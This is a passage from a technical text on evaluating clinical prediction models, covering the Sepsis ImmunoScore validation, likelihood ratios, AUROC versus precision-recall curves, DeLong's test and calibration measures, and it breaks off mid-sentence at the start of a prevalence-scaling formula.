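Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the immune response damages the body's own organs. Early antibiotics help, but the signs vary a lot between patients. In April 2024 Sepsis ImmunoScore became the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis authorised by the FDA. Doctors order it like a laboratory test for adults having a blood culture because of suspected infection. The software takes up to 22 inputs, including age, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood tests, and averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. It shows a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk groups.

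Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues published the main evidence in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* in November 2024. Several of them, including Bhargava, worked for Prenosis, which makes the device. They built the model on 2,366 patients and tested it on 698 others from three hospitals in Boston, Michigan and Chicago. The reference standard was sepsis at the time of testing or within the next 24 hours. Three doctors who didn't know the score reviewed each patient's full record and decided by majority whether the patient met that standard. Of the 698 patients, 151 (22%) did.

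| Group | Score | Patients | With sepsis | Risk (95% interval) | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 12.2 | 232 | 7 | 3% (1–6%) | 0.11 (0.05–0.23) |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 | 13% (8–19%) | 0.53 (0.34–0.82) |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 | 37% (31–43%) | 2.1 (1.8–2.5) |
| Very high | 87.2 and over | 33 | 23 | 70% (51–84%) | 8.3 (4.1–17.1) |

The risk rises from each group to the next, and the intervals of neighbouring groups do not overlap. According to FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the company fixed the boundaries before the validation began. The very high group is small because the company set the top boundary so that about 5% of patients would fall above it. Only ten patients in that group did not have sepsis, and this small number causes most of the uncertainty in the group's likelihood ratio.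 Where 5% of patients have sepsis, the estimated ratio of 8.3 gives a post-test risk of 30%, but the ends of its interval give 18% and 47%.

The formal goal was easier to meet than these results suggest. The risk had to rise from each group to the next, and the confidence intervals for low and high risk could not overlap, nor could those for medium and very high. The intervals of neighbouring groups could overlap. The goal set no minimum difference between the risks, so in a very large study a device with risks of 20%, 21%, 22% and 23% would have passed. The separation in the table is therefore better evidence for the device than the fact that it met its goal.

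Bhargava and colleagues also report a Cochran–Armitage test, which checks for an upward trend across ordered groups. A significant trend doesn't show that the groups are distinct. The proportions of patients who needed a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours were 2.6%, 3.8%, 6.5% and 9.1% in the four groups. The trend was significant (P = 0.008), but the confidence intervals of all four groups overlapped, and FDA counted this outcome as missing the goal.

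Small counts also affect the likelihood ratio for death. None of the 232 low-risk patients died in hospital. The confidence interval for their risk of death reaches 1.6%, so the true risk may not be zero. Yet the published likelihood ratio is 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, which suggests certainty. The usual formula cannot produce an interval here because it divides by the number of deaths in this group, which is zero.

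FDA's reviewers were concerned about the seven patients with sepsis in the low group, because a reassuring result could delay treatment. They found that these patients had done better than the others with sepsis. One went to intensive care and none died, whereas 13% of all the patients with sepsis died. But zero deaths among only seven patients is compatible with a true death rate as high as 41%.

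The likelihood ratios also depend on how the doctors defined sepsis. When the analysis included only patients on whom all three reviewers agreed, the ratio for the very high group rose from 8.3 to 15, and the risk intervals of the low and medium groups overlapped. Excluding disputed cases, which are hard to classify, can cause spectrum bias.

The low group's likelihood ratio also depends on when sepsis develops. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it when the software produced its result, and 52 developed it afterwards. The low group's ratio was 0.11 for all sepsis, but 0.05 for existing sepsis and 0.23 for later sepsis. A low score is therefore considerably better evidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis now than that the patient won't develop it later.

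The study left out about 7% of potentially eligible patients because they lacked measurements the software needs. These patients were more often in intensive care or already in hospital. Chen and colleagues suggest giving "no result" its own row in the table, with its own post-test risk and likelihood ratio, so that the table includes such patients. If a missing result is more common among patients who have the condition than among those who don't, its likelihood ratio will be above 1, so doctors should not treat it as neutral.

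Agreement statistics are appropriate in this evaluation for checking whether freezing blood samples changes patients' risk groups. The researchers had measured two of the blood markers in frozen samples, while hospitals will normally use fresh ones. When the company replaced the frozen measurement of one marker, procalcitonin, with a fresh one in 106 patients, 103 stayed in the same risk group and the other three moved to a neighbouring one. The resulting kappa of about 0.96, which can be calculated without knowing which patients had sepsis, shows that freezing hardly affects the grouping.

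### Whether the ratios hold elsewhere

Textbooks often present likelihood ratios as a fixed property of a test, which a doctor can combine with the prevalence in any clinic. AAFP considers this an advantage of likelihood ratios over predictive values. Its tutorial applies one set of ratios for the pneumonia score to primary care, where 4% of the patients have pneumonia, and to emergency departments, where 20% do. A score of 3 means a 34% risk of pneumonia in primary care and a 76% risk in emergency departments.

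The arithmetic is valid if only the number of diseased patients changes, because doubling every count in the diseased column leaves its proportions, and therefore the likelihood ratios, unchanged. But people with pneumonia in an emergency department are probably sicker than those who see a family doctor, and sicker patients tend to score higher. Likelihood ratios are calculated from the same proportions as sensitivity and specificity, so they change with the mix of patients. IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, had an LR− of 0.14 in its trial. In an eye hospital where half the cases threatened sight, its sensitivity would be higher and its LR− would fall to about 0.10.

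Wide groups can also combine patients with very different risks. The high group of Sepsis ImmunoScore covers more than half of the scale and contained 40% of the validation patients. If most "high" patients score about 35 at one hospital and about 80 at another, the label will indicate a different risk of sepsis at each hospital, even if sepsis is equally common in both.

A larger study allows a rough test of how well the ratios transfer to new patients. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the unchanged software in 6,027 patients at seven American hospitals. Of these patients, 35.2% had sepsis. The likelihood ratio was 0.15 in the low group and 9.8 in the very high group, compared with 0.11 and 8.3 before. The old ratios transferred much better than the old risks. Combining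 the old ratios with the new prevalence gives predicted risks of 6% and 82%, while carrying over the old risks gives 3% and 70%. The observed risks were 8% and 84%.

However, this was not a demanding test, because six of the seven hospitals had taken part in the earlier study, and those six supplied 88% of the patients. The new study excluded the patients used to train the model, but Watson and colleagues do not mention excluding those from the earlier validation, and the recruitment periods overlap. The method of defining sepsis also changed, from review by a panel of doctors to an automatic search of medical records. The automatic method had found sepsis in 32% of the original training patients, so part of the apparent rise in prevalence may come from the change in definition. The device's AUROC for sepsis ranged from 0.71 at one hospital to 0.84 at another. If patients with sepsis had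 the same distribution of scores at every hospital, and so did patients without it, the AUROC would vary only by chance. Some of the hospitals were small, so chance may explain part of the range.

Even the earlier validation was not fully independent of the model's development. FDA's summary describes the three hospitals as separate from those used to train and tune the model, but it also shows that two of them, in Michigan and Chicago, had supplied 180 of the 366 patients on whom the company checked the model before locking it. Those two hospitals provided about half of the validation patients, and only the Boston hospital was entirely new to the developers. The effect is probably small, because the company did not use data from the Michigan and Chicago hospitals for the main training.

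Given this evidence, a hospital can reasonably start with the published ratios and then count its own cases. In its authorisation order, FDA (2024) similarly requires the company to keep assessing how well the device works in real use, look for the causes of any change, and have procedures for telling users about current performance.

### How doctors use them

Likelihood ratios are easy to misuse. A doctor who multiplies the risk instead of the odds will turn a 5% risk and a ratio of 8 into 40%, when the right answer is 30%. At a 20% risk, the same mistake gives an impossible 160%. Teaching material can also contain errors. A sample table in the AAFP tutorial gives an adult with a 10% chance of a streptococcal throat infection a 30% chance after a finding with a ratio of 5, but the formula gives 36%.

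Counting the same evidence twice is harder to notice. Bhargava and colleagues recommend that doctors combine the score with their own assessment in a Bayesian way. Suppose a doctor sees that a patient has low blood pressure and is breathing fast, and raises the estimated risk of sepsis from 22% to 50%. The software then reports "very high", and multiplying the odds by 8.3 gives a risk of 89%. But blood pressure and breathing rate are among the three inputs that most influence the score, so the doctor has counted them twice and 89% is probably too high. It is safer for the doctor to start from the hospital's usual rate of sepsis among patients who have a blood culture, apply the ratio, and then adjust for information the software lacks, such as a scan.

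A device can spare doctors the calculation by displaying the risk in each group, but a group's label can mislead. Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary lists "sepsis likely" as the interpretation of a high result, yet 63% of the patients with a high result in the validation did not have sepsis. Where only 5% of patients have sepsis, about 90% of those with a high result would not have it. The score doesn't give the risk either, and FDA warns users that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis.

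FDA lists misinterpretation among the device's risks and requires testing to show that users can interpret the results correctly. In the published studies, researchers calculated the scores from stored samples and hospital records and did not examine how doctors would have interpreted or acted on them. Updike, Lopez-Espina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an FDA-Authorized AI Biomarker of Sepsis to Predict Mortality*, tested how well daily scores predicted death in 600 patients. FDA has not authorised this repeated use of the score.

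A planned study of 5,000 patients should provide more direct evidence about care. In April, Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, listed it as not yet recruiting, with completion expected in December 2027. Its main outcomes are sepsis diagnoses, compliance with an American standard for sepsis treatment, and events such as deaths and intensive treatment. None of these measures whether doctors estimate risk more accurately after seeing a patient's risk group.

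## Risk scores: ranking patients with the ROC curve

A risk score can be cut at any value, and each cut-off has its own sensitivity and specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis for every cut-off.

### Tracing the curve

The invented study of 1,000 patients from the previous section has so few groups that its curve can be worked out by hand. Start with a cut-off so high that nobody is positive, then lower it one group at a time:

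| Groups called positive | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Very high | 50% | 6.25% |
| High and above | 80% | 20% |
| Medium and above | 95% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% |

Straight lines between these five points form the curve. The slope of each line is the likelihood ratio of the group that has just become positive. The first line, for example, rises 50 percentage points over a width of 6.25, so its slope is 8. A score unrelated to the disease flags ill and healthy people at the same rate, so its curve runs along the diagonal.

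Each line has a trapezoid beneath it, whose area is its width times its average height. Adding the four trapezoids gives the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC:

$$0.0625 \times \frac{0 + 0.5}{2} + 0.1375 \times \frac{0.5 + 0.8}{2} + 0.3 \times \frac{0.8 + 0.95}{2} + 0.5 \times \frac{0.95 + 1}{2} = 0.855$$

A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

The area is also the chance that a random diseased patient scores above a random healthy one. The curve can be drawn by listing the patients from the highest score to the lowest and moving one step up for each diseased patient and one step right for each healthy one. With $d$ diseased and $h$ healthy patients, the steps divide the graph into $d \times h$ equal rectangles, one for every possible pair of a diseased and a healthy patient. A rectangle lies under the curve exactly when the diseased patient has the higher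 score. When a diseased and a healthy patient have the same score, the curve moves diagonally, and the pair counts as half.

Counting pairs in the invented study gives the same answer as the trapezoids. There are 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs. The ill patient is in the higher group in 125,400 of them and in the same group in 22,800. Counting each tie as half gives 125,400 + 11,400 = 136,800, which is 85.5% of the total.

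Van Calster and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.91 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.93) for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. This means that the woman with cancer had a higher predicted risk than the woman with a benign tumour in about 91% of pairs.

### What the area leaves out

Only the order of the scores affects the AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91. A predicted risk of 95% would become 0.95%, and a surgeon using the 10% cut-off would choose conservative surgery for everybody. Calibration, the accuracy of the probabilities themselves, needs separate measures.

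Two quite different curves can also have the same area. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.8. The score distributions they used imply these values:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1% | 32% | 4% |
| Sensitivity at a false positive rate of 10% | 56% | 34% |
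| False positive rate at a sensitivity of 95% | 81% | 53% |

Classifier A gives some ill patients higher scores than almost any healthy person gets, so it is much better for confirming disease. Classifier B rarely gives an ill patient a low score, so it is better for ruling disease out. Their ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 28%, and comparing only the areas under the curves would make the classifiers look equally good.

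Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC value makes a model useful, although developers often cite a high one as evidence that a model is ready for the clinic. Their reason is that the calculation leaves out the harm done by each kind of error. It also leaves out prevalence. Suppose a treatment is worth giving only to patients whose risk is at least 40%. The very high group in the invented study qualifies, with a risk of 67%. At 5% prevalence, that group's risk is only 30%, so the device would not change anybody's treatment, yet the AUROC is still 0.855.

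### Partial areas and chosen thresholds

Researchers who care about only one end of the curve sometimes measure just the area under that part. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, recommend this partial AUROC for people who mainly want to find positives among the top scores. They measure it up to a false positive rate of 10%. Dividing the partial area by the width of that range gives the average sensitivity within it, which is 45% for classifier A and 18% for classifier B, so the two are no longer tied.

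The strip can also run along the top of the graph. If sensitivity below 80% is unacceptable, only the top fifth of the graph counts. ADNEX has a partial area there of 0.14 out of a possible 0.20, which is an average specificity of about 70% across sensitivities from 80% to 100%.

Van Calster and colleagues calculate this figure only as an illustration, since they think a fixed minimum for sensitivity can't be justified. The right sensitivity depends on how common the disease is and how many false alarms come with it, and a fixed requirement, such as finding at least 90% of cancers, ignores both. In the invented study, a doctor might treat anyone with a risk of 10% or more. In a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, the medium group has a risk of 11%, so the doctor treats everyone from that group upwards and reaches a sensitivity of 95%. In a clinic where 2% are ill, only the very high group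 is above 10%, and the sensitivity is 50%. A minimum of 80% would rule out the best policy in the second clinic, even though the device and the doctor's values are the same in both.

The 10% limit on false positives is no easier to defend. Richardson and colleagues imagine a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 candidate antibodies, and suggest choosing a model by its partial area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false positive rate. At that rate, nearly 10,000 antibodies would be false positives, about a hundred times as many as the researcher can test.

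A simpler solution is to report sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds that doctors might use. In *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "rule-in" threshold with high specificity from a "rule-out" threshold with high sensitivity. They consider a compromise between the two less useful because it often suits neither purpose. They also warn that users of commercial devices can't always change the threshold, in which case results at other thresholds are of little use to them.

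Some model studies already report performance at stated thresholds. *Transformer-based deep learning ensemble framework predicts autism spectrum disorder* gives sensitivity, specificity and PPV at different risk thresholds, and specificity and PPV at the threshold where sensitivity is 50%. Thresholds stated as risks are safer for a device study because the team can write one, such as 10%, into the protocol beforehand. It can't find the threshold that gives 50% sensitivity in the test patients without looking at their results. A table of this kind also shows which threshold produced each result, which most ROC plots don't.

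### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers think the AUROC makes models for rare diseases look too good, and prefer the precision-recall curve. This curve plots precision (another name for PPV) against recall (another name for sensitivity) at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Software usually approximates this area by the average precision. To calculate it, the software lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies each rise in sensitivity by the precision at the new threshold, and adds up the products. ADNEX has an AUPRC of 0.89.

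The argument for the switch starts from a real problem. When a disease is rare, most of a device's alarms can be false, and the ROC curve doesn't show it. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate this with one point on classifier B's ROC curve. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, that point gives 500 true alarms and 160 false ones. With the same 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the point on the curve stays the same, but false alarms rise to 1,600 and precision falls from 76% to 24%.

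*Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* uses the AUPRC as its main metric on the grounds that a model that rarely predicts the outcome correctly can still have a low false positive rate and so a misleadingly high AUROC. *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia* gives a similar reason.

This reasoning is mistaken, because a model gains no area under the ROC curve by rarely raising an alarm. Its false positive rate and sensitivity are both low at that threshold, which puts it near the bottom left corner of the graph, where every ROC curve begins. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested random predictions at ratios of positives to negatives from 99:1 to 1:99. The average AUROC stayed at about 0.5, but single runs could reach about 0.75 by chance. An AUROC based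 on very few ill patients is imprecise, so a high one needs a confidence interval to be credible.

Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading. In their view, the AUPRC is usually lower for rare diseases because it measures something else. They object that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation, ignores true negatives and changes with prevalence. The version of their paper published in December 2025, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, keeps the AUROC on its short list of essential measures and leaves out the AUPRC.

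The AUPRC's dependence on prevalence is a serious drawback for device studies, which often recruit extra patients with the disease. In the invented study, the AUPRC, calculated as average precision, is 0.54 at a prevalence of 20% and 0.22 at 5%, even though the likelihood ratios are the same. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that recruitment based solely on disease status does not affect the AUROC.

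There is also no simple way to correct for this. A useless model has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so two obvious corrections are to subtract the prevalence or divide by it. Subtracting gives 0.34 and 0.17, which makes the device look worse where the disease is rarer, but dividing gives 2.7 and 4.3, which makes it look better there. Richardson and colleagues found the same difficulty in simulations and concluded that the effect of prevalence differs between classifiers.

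McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out what separates the two areas mathematically. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen ill patient, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the false positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and $p$ the prevalence. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1 - p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

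where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over ill patients. The denominator on the right is the share of all patients who score above $t$. Near the top of the ranking this share is small, so a false positive there lowers the AUPRC a great deal. All false positives count equally in the AUROC.

Suppose a model ranks ten patients, and the three ill ones come second, third and eighth. Moving the ill patient in second place up to first raises the AUROC by 0.05, and so does moving the one in eighth place up to seventh. The AUPRC rises by 0.17 for the change at the top but by only 0.02 for the lower one. Yet in screening, doctors are likely to miss the ill patient in eighth place, not the two near the top.

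McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the AUROC when missed cases are especially harmful, as in early cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how a model will be used. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, for example when choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. For screening, the AUROC is better than the AUPRC but still not ideal, because neither metric gives extra weight to low-ranked cases.

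The choice between AUROC and AUPRC can change which model ranks first. When Saito and Rehmsmeier retested five gene-finding programs on data in which fewer than 1% of candidates were real, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.89, against 0.77 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC (0.11, against 0.05 for RNAmicro) because it did better among the top scores.

McDermott and colleagues also argue that the AUPRC can be unfair. If a disease is much more common in one group of patients, that group tends to fill the top of the ranking, where improvements raise the AUPRC most. They proved a version of this for models that are perfectly calibrated in the lower-prevalence group. They then simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose among random changes to the ranking. Using the AUPRC to choose made the model worse at ranking patients in the 1% group, whereas using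 the AUROC improved both groups together. The evidence from real data is more limited. They compared groups by sex and race in four datasets, and the results were mixed where prevalences were similar. The bias grew with the difference in prevalence, but that trend is based on only eight comparisons.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. The belief has persisted despite this criticism. Klontzas and colleagues cite McDermott's paper but still describe the AUROC as "misleadingly high" when disease is rare, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it deceptive under severe imbalance.

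*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, 2026) reports results that look like strong evidence for the sceptics because the threshold was too high for an uncommon outcome. In data on 17,018 patients admitted to Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19, a model for predicting dialysis had an AUROC of 0.928. At a threshold of 50%, it identified only 37% of the patients who went on to need dialysis, and only 54% of its alarms were right. But just 9.5% of the patients needed dialysis. With an outcome that uncommon, even an excellent model will give many of the affected patients a risk of 20% or 30%, and a 50% threshold misses all of them. As with the American diabetes model, the AUROC implies that a better threshold exists, because sensitivity and specificity must add up to at least 1.62 at some threshold, compared with about 1.34 at 50%.

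Ventura also reports that rebalancing the training data raised sensitivity, lowered precision and barely changed the AUROC. This would happen if rebalancing mostly moved the model along the same ROC curve, which lowering the threshold would have done without retraining. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* probably has the same problem. It argues for the AUPRC partly because models with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 had a sensitivity of only 7% to 8% at the default threshold.

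The sceptics have a point about very easy cases. If the invented study added 800 people so obviously well that they all scored below every ill patient, its AUROC would rise from 0.855 to 0.93 and its AUPRC would stay at 0.54. Richardson and colleagues found the same effect when they added low-scoring negatives to real data. They argue that the AUROC should rise because the task has become easier. That's true, but padding a study with easy cases causes spectrum bias in the AUROC, just as it does in specificity. A hospital can learn far more about false alarms from the PPV at the intended threshold and local prevalence than from an average over thresholds that nobody will use.

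### Comparing two AUROCs

When two models score the same patients, their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample, because a sample with many difficult cases lowers both. A test of the difference has to allow for this:

$$z = \frac{A_1 - A_2}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(A_1) + \text{Var}(A_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2)}}$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two areas, and a $z$ beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. DeLong's test is the most common way to estimate the variances and covariance under the root. For each ill patient, it calculates the share of healthy patients ranked lower, and for each healthy patient, the share of ill patients ranked higher. The spread of these shares gives the variances, and how much the two models' shares vary together gives the covariance.

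*Association between the perivascular fat attenuation index and CCTA-defined anatomically significant left anterior descending coronary artery stenosis* used the test on models for detecting a narrowed heart artery in 160 patients. A composite model had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.902 for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The difference of 0.013 was significant ($z$ = 2.32, P = 0.020). These figures imply a standard error of about 0.006 and a confidence interval for the difference of roughly 0.002 to 0.024. If the researchers had tested each model on a separate group of 160 people, half ill and half healthy, the standard error would have been about 0.034 and the same difference would have been far from significant.

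The study rightly describes the advantage as small. It is also less certain than the P value suggests, because the researchers made five comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. A simple correction would require a P value below 0.01.

According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, DeLong's test also assumes that both models were finished before the test and that the test patients are independent of the training data. Researchers often overlook this condition. If they fit a composite model to the same patients on whom they test it, the model will tend to rank those patients slightly better than its best single component does, even when the other components add nothing.

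Cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of a dataset in turn after training it on the rest, breaks the condition less obviously. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models that were equally good by design. DeLong's test should have found a significant difference 5% of the time, but it found one 21% of the time after one round of tenfold cross-validation and 77% after 30 rounds. They also examined 210 studies in leading journals and found that 97% had used a test that does not account for this problem. A company can avoid the problem by freezing its device and testing it on new patients.

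If doctors will use the device as an aid, the more relevant comparison may be between their AUROCs with and without it. Petrick and colleagues describe studies in which several doctors rate the same images both ways. Both doctors and patients vary, so the analysis has to account for both kinds of variation if the result is to apply to doctors outside the study.

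## Risk scores: calibration of predicted probabilities

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. ADNEX ranks ovarian tumours well, but the probabilities it gave the 894 women in transIOTA were too low. They add up to about 353 expected cancers, but 434 of the women had cancer. The AUROC can't reveal such errors, yet it is the only measure many developers check. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

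### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four levels, each stricter than the one before:

- mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the disease;
- weak calibration: in addition, the predictions are on average neither too extreme nor too close to the prevalence;
- moderate calibration: of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% have the disease, and the same holds for every other predicted risk;
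- strong calibration: the predicted risk is right for every combination of the patient characteristics that the model uses.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines moderate calibration as $P(Y = 1 \mid S = r) = r$, where $S$ is the predicted risk and $Y = 1$ means the patient has the disease. A model that reaches one level of calibration also reaches every lower level.

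A model can have moderate calibration without strong calibration. Suppose it gives a risk of 10% to 100 premenopausal and 100 postmenopausal women. If 5 of the premenopausal women and 15 of the postmenopausal women have cancer, 10% is right overall but wrong for both groups. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian. Researchers can get closer to it by checking subgroups separately, as Van Calster and colleagues did for ADNEX by menopausal status. Researchers can measure it fully only in simulations, where they know each patient's true risk. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses simulated patients and averages the distance between each patient's predicted and true risk.

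### The average and the spread

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E ratio) measures mean calibration by dividing the number of patients with the disease by the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX it was 1.23 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.29), so there were 23% more cancers than predicted. The average predicted risk was about 40%, and 49% of the women had cancer.

The calibration intercept and slope use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

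$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The calibration intercept is the constant that, when added to every patient's predicted log-odds, makes the expected number of cases equal the observed number. A positive intercept means the predictions were too low. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01). Adding 0.81 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.25, which raises a predicted risk of 10% to 20% and one of 50% to 69%.

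The calibration slope checks the spread. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the true diagnosis on the predicted log-odds,

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y = 1) = a + b \times \text{logit}(\hat p)$$

and the slope is $b$. If it is below 1, the predictions were too extreme: too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. If it is above 1, they were too cautious. (A supplementary table by Van Calster and colleagues has these two directions the wrong way round, although their main text is right.) ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so its spread was about right. Almost all of its error was in the general level of risk.

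A model for diagnosing narrowed heart arteries was developed using data on 5,677 patients from 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04. The low slope means that the predictions were too extreme. A slope of 0.63 alone would mean that a predicted 90% should have been 80%, and a predicted 10% should have been 20%. Slopes this low often come from overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. The negative intercept means that the predictions were also too high overall. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the development data, which would suggest predictions that were too low, so comparing prevalences can't replace checking the predictions.

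### The calibration plot

A good intercept and slope don't guarantee that the predicted risks are right. Here is an invented study of 200 patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the disease | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| 30% | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| 70% | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 90% | 50 | 48 | 96% |

The model predicted 100 cases in total and 100 occurred, so its O:E ratio is 1. Its calibration intercept is exactly 0 and its calibration slope is exactly 1, but every prediction is off by six percentage points.

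A calibration plot shows these errors. It has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis, so the points for a well-calibrated model lie close to the diagonal. In the invented study, the points lie above the diagonal at both ends and below it in the middle.

Models rarely give many patients exactly the same risk, so the analyst has to estimate the observed risk from patients with similar predictions. The analyst can sort patients by predicted risk and divide them into five or ten equal-sized groups, or fit a smooth curve, for example with loess, which runs a separate regression around each point. Van Calster and colleagues did both for ADNEX, with ten groups of about 89 women. The curve was almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk across nearly the whole range.

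Van Calster and colleagues recommend the calibration plot, with confidence intervals, as the main check on calibration. They prefer smoothing to grouping because patients in the same group can have quite different predictions.

### Summaries of the plot

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups, weighted by group size. The integrated calibration index (ICI) does the same for a smooth curve:

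$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{N_g}{N}\left|\bar p_g - \bar y_g\right|, \qquad \text{ICI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat p_i - o_i\right|$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of patients in group $g$, $\bar p_g$ their average predicted risk and $\bar y_g$ the share with the disease. In the second formula, $o_i$ is the height of the smooth curve at patient $i$'s predicted risk. ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091 and an ICI of 0.094. Both are close to the nine-point gap between its average prediction and the prevalence, as expected when nearly all the errors are in the same direction.

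The ECE depends on how the analyst forms the groups. In the invented study, it is 0.06 with four groups. If the analyst merges the lower two groups and the upper two, the predicted and observed risks match, at 20% in the lower group and 80% in the upper, and the ECE falls to 0. The ICI also depends on the smoother. A smoother that could draw only straight lines on the log-odds scale would give an ICI of 0 here. Sources differ on how much the grouping matters in practice. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the ECE as severely affected by it, but *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found only moderate changes when it varied the number of groups for several clinical models.

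Both measures also tend to be too high, especially in small studies. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, explain why. Chance moves the estimated curve above the diagonal in some places and below it in others, and taking absolute values makes both kinds of deviation positive, so they can't cancel out. If the model is perfectly calibrated and the curve's standard error at some point is $\sigma$, the average measured error there is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, instead of 0.

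In simulations by Van Calster and colleagues with 1,000 patients per study, random variation gave even the correct probabilities an average ECE of 0.033 and an average ICI of 0.021. It also explains why, after the researchers corrected ADNEX's probabilities, the 95% interval for its ECE was 0.019 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate of 0.017. Each bootstrap sample adds more random variation to the data, which raises the ECE.

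This bias can distort comparisons between groups of patients. A model that is equally well calibrated for two ethnic groups will appear worse for the smaller one, because the curve for that group is less precise. Of the four corrections Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested, the one that removed the most bias shrinks all the errors along the curve by a single factor, chosen so that the reduced errors plus chance variation would produce the observed average error. When there was little bias, this correction could make the estimates slightly less accurate.

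Neither summary shows the direction of the errors. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. Two of them had similar ECEs (0.099 and 0.118) but very different calibration slopes (0.65 and 2.69). The first model's predictions were too extreme and the second's were far too cautious, so they need opposite corrections.

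The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, an older method, compares observed and expected cases in each group and produces a P value. Van Calster and colleagues discourage it because the P value depends heavily on the number of patients and doesn't show the size or direction of the errors. For the 200 invented patients, P is 0.22, which a company might present as evidence of good calibration. With 2,000 patients and the same six-point errors, P would be far below 0.001. With about 12,000 patients, errors of only one point would be statistically significant.

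### Training on an artificial mix

A model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients gives probabilities that are too high in a clinic where few people are ill. Chen and colleagues recommend prevalence scaling, which corrects the probabilities with Bayes' theorem.

The correction follows from the rule that post-test odds are pre-test odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Let $s$ be the model's score, $\pi_0$ the prevalence in the training data and $\pi$ the prevalence in the clinic. If $s$ is a correct probability for the training mix, then

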